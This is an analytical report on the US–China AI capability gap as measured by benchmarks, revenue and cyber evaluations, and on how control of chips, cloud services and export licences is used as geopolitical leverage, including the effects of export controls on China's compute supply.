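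On 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored about two points higher. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind. Under the looser rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Its lag would then be measured from the release of the first clearly better model.

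The looser rule gives a shorter lag when the index is less precise. It is useful for estimating the most recent closed model that an open model might plausibly match, but six months is a better estimate of the American lead from the same data. The remaining month probably arises because companies release models in jumps, whereas the 14-point trend is a smooth line.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal 16 months. If the leader speeds up, the lag can shrink even when the follower is as far behind in ability as before.

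In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared countries instead of open and closed models. It found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. This analysis treats models within one point of each other as equal, a stricter test than the 5 per cent rule. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag of open-weight models at three months. American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series probably account for some of the difference, since they were among the leaders early in the period.

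### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in CAISI's evaluation and shows why the measured gap depends on the choice of tests.

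| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
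| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek is close to both American models in the first four rows and well behind in the last three. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so developers have had little chance to train on them. CAISI built the hacking test from challenges on a public training site, and DeepSeek's own report does not include that test.

On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 has three times the odds and would solve it 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so it would succeed 93 per cent of the time. A CAISI point happens to be almost the same size as an Arena point, so leads on the two scales can be compared. Opus 4.6 led one leading Chinese model by 39 points when users voted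 on answers and another by 199 when CAISI measured tasks solved. The rest of the contrast between "2.7 per cent" and "eight months" comes from dividing the first gap by an arbitrary number and converting the second into time.

CAISI's result is open to two objections. Outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench. The Commerce Department also issues the export licences that are meant to hold China back, so it has an interest in how large the gap appears. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the graduate-level science test to check that it was running the model correctly.

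The weighting is a more serious problem. Mathematics has three tests in CAISI's published table of nine, while cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one each. If those nine were the whole suite, the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst would carry half the total weight. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its statistical model. It gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed amount of text to work with. This makes the comparison fair, but it may understate the ability of a model that does better with its own tools or more time.

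Epoch AI's data nevertheless support CAISI on V4 Pro, which they put at 149.2 points, just short of GPT-5's 150. But they put Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro, at 151.0. Counting from the release of the first American model with a higher score, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind when it came out and Kimi K2.6 was five. The frontier usually advances 1.8 points in less than seven weeks, but here that difference changed the lag by three and a half months because GPT-5's score fell between the two. CAISI's estimate of eight months was good for DeepSeek but probably a little high for China's best model in April 2026.

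### Kimi K3 and the figures for autumn 2026

The debate over the gap started again in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. scaling01 points out that two-thirds of those benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, few tested mathematics, and none tested cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

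Depending on the index and the rule, Kimi K3 was anywhere from one to six months behind:

| Index | How the lag was calculated | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | From the nearest American models above and below | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From the nearest American models above and below | 4.4–5.3 |
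| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between fitted trend lines | 6.1 |

The figures are scaling01's, and the ECI rows used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later gave the model 157.3, which is still between the same two American models, so the third row is still correct. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models for people choosing which to use, sets the weights of its tests by hand. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the company's index. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, but Chinese labs can raise their scores a lot by concentrating on those skills.

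CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which partly addresses the concern about an American agency judging Chinese models alone. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot's announcement. It included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete, working attack from a known software vulnerability.

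The most careful estimates of the lag are now in cybersecurity, because governments want to know how soon anyone with a computer could have a dangerous ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of its two methods, according to The Decoder, used 70 tasks ranging from non-technical work to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

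Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well at attacking three simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June.

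The lag looks shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better, so two analysts can differ by a month just because they wrote a month apart.

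Raschka also counts from the day the weights became public, which is right for a question about open-weight models but slightly overstates China's lag. Moonshot had offered the model to customers in October, so the company was only one to two months behind on this index. The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between countries, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, or about three months behind Kimi.

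The estimates of three months and six to seven months can both be right, because the gap varies by task. Chinese labs are closest on the programming and agent tasks that customers pay for and that count heavily in the popular indexes. They look further behind in hacking, where American labs recently made some of their largest advances of 2026. AISI singles out Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from the spring.

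### What the public measures miss

A model can score higher on well-known tests because its developers trained it on very similar problems or accidentally included the answers in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open-weight models four to six months behind on nine public tests but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Such training is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the private tests may also involve different or harder skills. A test that few labs would have trained for helps to separate the two explanations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

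Old tests also stop distinguishing between the leading models. DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored 95 or 96 per cent on the mathematics competition in CAISI's table. SemiAnalysis compares open-weight and closed models on the tests of each period and finds that open models repeatedly catch up on old tests as closed models move on to harder ones. On the first period's tests, Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, when newer closed models had already moved on, so a comparison using only the old tests would have shown parity.

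Counting unreleased models could add months to the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, to the public on 9 June. An equally capable Chinese model would appear three and a half months less behind if its lag were measured from June instead of February. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks that American labs test theirs for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the American lead.

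Differences in reliability are harder to see in a benchmark score. Suppose one model completes each step of a job correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but in a 50-step job where any mistake means failure, the first would succeed 61 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent.

Tests of long tasks capture some of this. METR, an American evaluator, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates from METR's data that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can do tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure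 is close to the independent ones. But a company can't hand over work to a model that fails half the time, and the lag at 95 or 99 per cent reliability could be quite different.

Finally, capability scores usually leave out cost, where Chinese models often do well. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 per cent of the price. Price lists can mislead, because a model that writes twice as much text to reach an answer costs twice as much at the same price per token. CAISI therefore compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on the cost of tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

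On present evidence, Chinese models are two to four months behind American ones on the kinds of work that popular indexes emphasise, and about six to eight months behind on unfamiliar or private tests. The second range is the better estimate of the lead in general ability, though it covers only models that companies have released.

### Revenue and use

The gap looks very different when measured by revenue. Six Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers pay for reliability, support and trust as well as ability, so revenue reflects some of what benchmarks leave out.

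However, revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because Chinese developers charge less. If they charged 30 per cent of the American price on average, a tenth of the American revenue would mean about a third of the American use. That price ratio is an illustration based on Mozilla's comparison of one leading open-weight model with Claude Fable 5, and actual discounts vary widely. Developers also usually earn nothing when somebody else runs their open-weight models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so much of their use probably doesn't appear in any Chinese company's accounts.

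Downloads don't measure use well either. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system downloads the same model every night. Small models also get more downloads than large ones because they run on ordinary computers. A country can therefore lead in downloads with models that are far behind the frontier.

Revenue matters most for the future of the lead, because it pays for the next generation of chips and models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. Open models should gain share in repetitive automated work, while closed labs may keep an edge by training directly on user feedback. A lab with few paying customers has less money to invest and may also have less of that feedback.

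Developers also gain less leverage over the people who use their models when the models are open. A company that uses Claude through Anthropic can lose access in a day, but a German company that runs Kimi on its own servers can keep doing so whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government later decides, because nobody can recall the weights.

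## How control of chips and clouds is used to influence others

A buyer of chips, cloud services or closed models depends on a seller that can stop serving it, unlike a user of open weights. A government with authority over the seller can use this dependence to pressure the buyer. Much of the theory of how this works comes from banking, where the United States applied such pressure years before AI chips mattered.

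### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate. A new bank joins the payment network that other banks already use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries, above all the United States. Companies build these hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

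Farrell and Newman call watching what passes through a hub the "panopticon effect", and cutting someone off from it the "chokepoint effect". One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist finance. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union law.

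A state also needs suitable institutions to turn this control into influence. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the US government could compel American internet companies to hand over foreigners' data, but no agency could make them drop another country's users. The government's powers over AI chips are nearly the opposite. BIS can stop a sale, but once a chip has left the country, the government cannot easily see who uses it or what for. A cloud company can in principle both monitor customers and cut them off, because it keeps the chips.

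### When a threat changes what the target does

A threat to cut someone off works only if giving in leaves the target better off than refusing. Suppose losing access would cost the target L and meeting the demand would cost it C. The target expects to lose access with probability p if it refuses, and with probability q even if it complies. It should comply when

(p − q) × L > C

If L is $10 billion, p is 80 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the target should accept any demand that costs it less than $7 billion. If it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of losing access even after complying, the limit falls to $2 billion.

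The conditions for leverage follow from the inequality. L is large only if there are few suppliers and no quick substitute. For p to be high, the government making the threat must be able to detect a breach and have legal authority over the firms that would have to stop selling. Finally, q is low only if the target believes the promise to keep or restore its access.

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, proposes similar tests for a chokepoint and adds that the harm must fall mainly on the target, since a government is unlikely to carry out a threat that would badly hurt its own economy. He puts the necessary market share near 90 per cent. Early in 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, but masks are easy to make, and American factories quadrupled their output of one important type within a year. AI chips come much closer to passing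 the tests, with Nvidia alone holding more than 85 per cent of the market by Fishman's figures. Cloud services fall short of his threshold because four American companies together have a little over 70 per cent of the world market, so a customer that loses one can usually switch to another or to a foreign provider.

Powerful states that make threats often neglect to assure the target that it will be spared if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a threat needs a credible assurance of this kind to succeed, and that a reputation for restraint helps make the assurance credible. Pauly finds in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, often because the target expects to be punished even if it complies. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the assurance less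 believable.

Most American chip controls on China are meant to slow the country down, and they make no demand that China could meet to get the chips back. Fishman calls this attrition, and points out that it conflicts with deterrence. To deter an attack on Taiwan by threatening to cut off chips, Washington would first want China to buy as many as possible, whereas to weaken China before a war, it would cut off the chips now. A target of attrition has nothing to gain by complying, so its best response is to find substitutes.

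### The legal powers

| Lever | Usual legal basis | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | New chips and machines, including many made abroad |
| Cloud suspension | The provider's contract, or sanctions | Computing that a customer already uses |
| Demands for data | CLOUD Act of 2018 | Data an American provider controls in any country |
| Refusal of model access | The developer's terms of service | Closed models only |
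| Conditional supply | Export licences and negotiated agreements | Future deliveries |

### Export licences and foreign-made goods

American export law covers many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if its factory relies on equipment derived from them, as practically every advanced chip factory does. TSMC obeys because it needs American tools and customers.

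The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows what an export ban can do when the target can get it lifted by making concessions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because the company had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could no longer buy Qualcomm's chips and, as Fishman recounts, announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased. China's leader, Xi Jinping, asked President Trump for a reprieve. ZTE paid $1 billion, put $400 million more in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department, which lifted the ban that July. The United States got what it demanded from the company. But according to Farrell and Newman, the ban also appears to have led the Chinese government to rethink its reliance on foreign chips, so it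 probably reduced American leverage over China.

Huawei had no comparable way to avoid American restrictions. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips with American technology. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last legal deliveries to the company that September. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. Outsiders discovered its later purchases from TSMC through Sophgo when they took finished chips apart.

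The United States applies the rule more cautiously to allies. When it extended the rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had agreed to controls of their own. It had a legal argument for applying the rule to ASML but preferred to negotiate with the Dutch government.

### Cloud suspension and customer checks

A cloud company can limit or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore recommends controlling large customers through the cloud instead of banning them from it. Providers would verify the identity of their biggest customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the government. They already record each customer's use for billing. The Commerce Department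 proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. The November 2026 rule reaches the same customers indirectly, by requiring chip sellers to consider whom a data centre serves.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later the company announced a formal review by an outside law firm (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The legal basis was Microsoft's own terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

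Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the sources were right, Microsoft's withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance.

The case also shows that a cloud company may know little about its customers. Microsoft searched its own accounts and messages rather than the unit's data, because it promises customers privacy. It found evidence that the unit stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft couldn't obtain. A provider can measure how much computing a customer uses far more easily than it can learn the purpose, so customer checks are better suited to rules about quantity than to rules about purpose.

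Other governments can also use American clouds to exert influence. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, sued in Delhi and turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored the services within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Europe and India could each put pressure on Microsoft because it does business in both.

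### Legal demands for data

American courts can order an American cloud company to produce data that it stores abroad. In 2013 prosecutors in a drugs case obtained a warrant for a customer's emails on a Microsoft server in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which extended the law to any data within a provider's control, wherever it is stored, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant. Richardson and colleagues note that China has laws with a similar reach over its own companies.

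Under the PRISM programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the government used separate intelligence powers to compel American technology companies to hand over foreigners' communications. The person under surveillance usually doesn't know about it and so faces no demand to accept or refuse. The government can use what it learns in negotiations or to find other weaknesses.

Customers abroad may leave American cloud providers because they fear that American authorities will demand their data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys that the provider doesn't hold, but this helps less with AI, because a model usually has to process the text unencrypted.

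### Refusing model access by country

So far, refusals to provide models have come mainly from their developers. OpenAI did not offer its models in China, but many Chinese programmers used them anyway until July 2024, when the company began blocking their connections. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered free use to customers who switched. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through Azure. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate.

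Neither developer set a condition that ordinary Chinese customers could meet to regain access. The customers switched suppliers, and the restrictions gave Chinese developers business they might otherwise have had to win on quality. Refusing access can still keep the strongest models from people who would misuse or copy them, but it gives little leverage while a model a few months behind is available for download.

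The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it.

### The Gulf agreements and the American AI export programme

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a buyer changing its behavior to get American chips. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that chips or know-how would leak to China. G42 agreed to remove the Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments.

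Larger deals followed. In May 2025 the two countries announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates also pledged to invest in American data centres. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, provided they meet security and reporting requirements. Each allocation is equivalent to about 88,000 H100s.

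The demand succeeded because the Emirates gave up little by meeting it compared with what they stood to gain. Huawei could not offer comparable chips in any quantity. Staged licences also helped each side trust the other, since each delivery showed that Washington was keeping its promise and the prospect of the next one gave G42 a reason to keep its own. G42 has bought from other chip designers, notably Cerebras, but Cerebras is American too. The leverage will weaken if the Gulf companies ever have all the chips they need, because it depends on withholding new chips, and Washington can't retrieve those already delivered.

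The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, aims to spread this kind of dependence. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps selected groups with financing and diplomacy. A buyer of a whole package would find it harder to replace any single part. Fishman quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as wanting China "addicted" to American chips, and the programme applies a milder form of that idea to friendly countries. In the inequality, the programme raises L now, and any demand would come later. Buyers can see this too, and some will pay extra to keep a second supplier.

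### Using compute to enforce safety rules

The same control over hardware could also be used to make AI developers follow safety rules. Large training runs need thousands of chips from a few suppliers, so a government could identify the developers and deny computing power to those that break the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and an international registry could record who owns each AI chip. More ambitiously, chipmakers could limit the links between chips so that buyers can't combine them into very large clusters, or design hardware that runs a risky job only if several parties approve.

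Reporting is the most practical of these, because providers can estimate training compute from the chip-hours they bill. An H100 that achieves 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If a rule applied above 10²⁶ operations, a training run at that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,500 H100s for three months, which no provider would overlook. A developer could split the work among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

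Fixed computing thresholds become less useful as more efficient algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro falls just below that threshold. A regulator can lower the threshold, but it then has to monitor many more developers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring could expose private or commercially sensitive information, concentrate power and encourage buyers to avoid controlled hardware. They would exempt small-scale computing for these reasons.

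Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum AI standards. The published conditions on chip sales to the Gulf concern security and diversion to China, not the safety of the models. The United States would have to weigh a safety condition against those demands, because a buyer will accept only so much in total before it looks for another supplier.

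### China's rare-earth restrictions

In 2025 China used a chokepoint of its own, its dominance of rare earth refining. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Fishman reports that China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He also cites government researchers who estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. That seems high for a single metal, but even a tenth of that loss would be many times what China would lose in sales.

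In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences for several rare earths. Within weeks Ford had to close a car factory temporarily. The United States agreed to scale back tariffs in return for relief from these controls. In July it also lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May, and allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20. Lutnick said publicly that the H20 decision was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets.

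The second round followed the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended American restrictions to companies owned by those already restricted. In October China announced that even foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained more than a trace of certain Chinese rare earths. Washington had used much the same legal technique against Huawei. Both governments then suspended their new rules. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions on the same day (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*), and both now end on 10 January 2027. China has separately paused its restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, 2026, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*).

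The matching dates are strong evidence that Washington traded the Affiliates Rule for rare earths, and Lutnick's statement is good evidence that H20 sales were part of a trade too. The evidence is weaker for the H200. Fishman includes the easing of rules on advanced Nvidia chips among the concessions, but Nvidia had lobbied for these sales, and the administration also wanted a share of the revenue.

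Analysts disagree about how long China can keep its hold on rare earths. The economist Adam Posen argued in 2025 that China could answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. Fishman replies that rare-earth refining is expensive and dirty but not especially hard, whereas nobody can soon replace the dollar or the most advanced chips. But a typical mine takes nine years to reach production, and even the US Treasury secretary's optimistic estimate for breaking China's hold was two years. Fishman thinks the United States gave way because it would not tolerate the economic pain. For the next few years, that tolerance matters more than whose technology is harder to copy, since China can answer a new chip control by reinstating the rare-earth controls it has suspended. Farrell concludes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) that America must adjust to a world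 in which other countries have chokepoints too.

### European clouds

Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the greatest danger to American network power was losing allies, because Europeans could build alternatives but had seen little reason to. Several events have since given them a reason. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself. The case still worried European governments, because the court sits in The Hague and depended on an American supplier.

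On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would sort cloud services into four assurance levels and have public bodies assess their risks before buying. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the proposal aims to increase computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign providers. Legislators are still considering it.

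The likely effect of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is disputed. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) concludes that American providers could not legally meet its standards because the CLOUD Act would still apply to them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, calls the proposal discriminatory (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). But Irion and Warso, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expect it mostly to preserve the status quo, partly because many public services would not meet its legal threshold of contributing to "the preservation of public order". Both readings could be right if the strictest levels of the standards exclude American companies but few services have to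 use them.

American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" clouds, with local data centres and sometimes local staff. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these offers with the twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, under which foreign companies controlled an industry on the host country's territory. Oil states eventually took over their wells, which kept producing, but a government that took over a data centre would need the original suppliers to replace its ageing chips within a few years.

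A cloud that Europeans own and run would offer more protection against American data demands and account suspensions. It would do little to reduce dependence on American export licences, because its operators would still have to buy American-designed chips until someone else makes good ones in quantity.

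## What export controls have done to China's computing supply

Washington has withheld more chips from China than from any other country. The effect of the export controls is harder to measure than the number of chips China has, because it also requires knowing how much compute China would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

### What China would have bought

Chinese companies' spending on chips is the most concrete clue to the controls' effect. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the weakened chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, between 2024 and the halt in sales in April 2025. Together they had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. If an H100 cost $25,000, the same money would have bought 720,000 of them, so the controls cut the arithmetic speed it could buy by roughly 70 per cent.

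The export controls still let Chinese companies buy chips with high memory bandwidth. The $18 billion they spent on H20s bought about 1.5 million chips, each with more bandwidth than an H100. The same spending on H100s would have given them less than half as much total bandwidth. Until April 2025, the controls therefore made it much more expensive to train models in China but probably not to run them.

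A broader estimate starts from market share. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few smaller restricted markets had been bringing in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia designed about 67 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If China had kept its old share, it would have bought

20 million × 0.67 × (0.20 to 0.25) = 2.7 to 3.4 million H100e

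ChinaTalk counts 1.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in Huawei's chips and legal imports combined. Huawei made about 530,000 of those in 2025 alone, which leaves less than 700,000 for legal imports. ChinaTalk also counts about 400,000 smuggled H100e. China therefore has at most 1.1 million H100e of American chips in the country, well under half of what its old market share implies. Chinese companies rent about another million abroad, which reduces the shortfall to between a fifth and two-fifths of the implied amount.

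This is only a rough guide, because Chinese companies might not have kept their share even without export controls. American spending on data centres grew very fast after 2022, and TSMC couldn't make enough chips for everyone, so Chinese buyers would have had to outbid Microsoft and Meta for many of the extra chips. On the other hand, Huawei might have made more chips if TSMC had been free to supply it.

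The Chinese government is also responsible for part of China's chip shortfall since July 2025. When Washington allowed H20 sales again that month, Beijing restricted imports.

Even China's total computing supply is uncertain. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of AI clusters planned up to 2030 because they had too little information. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has good reason to hide its weaknesses and strengths, and that Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late.

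The controls on chipmaking machines may have held China back more than the controls on chips, but their effect is even harder to estimate. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2019 if the United States had not pressed the Dutch government. He expects that SMIC would then have bought many more, that Beijing would have paid for the expansion, and that SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. China's memory makers would also have benefited from better tools. The blocked sale is documented, but the rest is conjecture. EUV machines do not guarantee success, since Samsung and Intel have had them for years and are still far behind TSMC.

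### Signs of a real shortage

China's share of world compute has probably fallen. If China bought a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's chips, it would have 13 to 17 per cent of the world's compute from Nvidia alone, at Nvidia's present share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent has ended up in China since 2022, including chips China made itself. The American boom would have lowered China's share somewhat even without controls.

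Chip counts understate the effect of export controls because many of China's chips are much slower. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, excluding smuggled chips and foreign clouds. That would give China almost a quarter of the two countries' combined total. But 1.9 million of China's projected chips were H20s or similar B20s, which, at the H20's speed, would equal fewer than 300,000 H100s.

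Prices are better evidence because they show how much buyers value banned chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few companies would pay that if they could buy the same chips legally, or if Huawei's chips were nearly as good and easy to get.

Chinese developers also say that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has repeatedly called access to chips his biggest challenge, according to Miller. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting inference or making it more expensive. Executives may find sanctions a convenient excuse, but DeepSeek did have to restrict access to its paid service after it released R1, and Miller presumes that it lacked the chips to meet demand.

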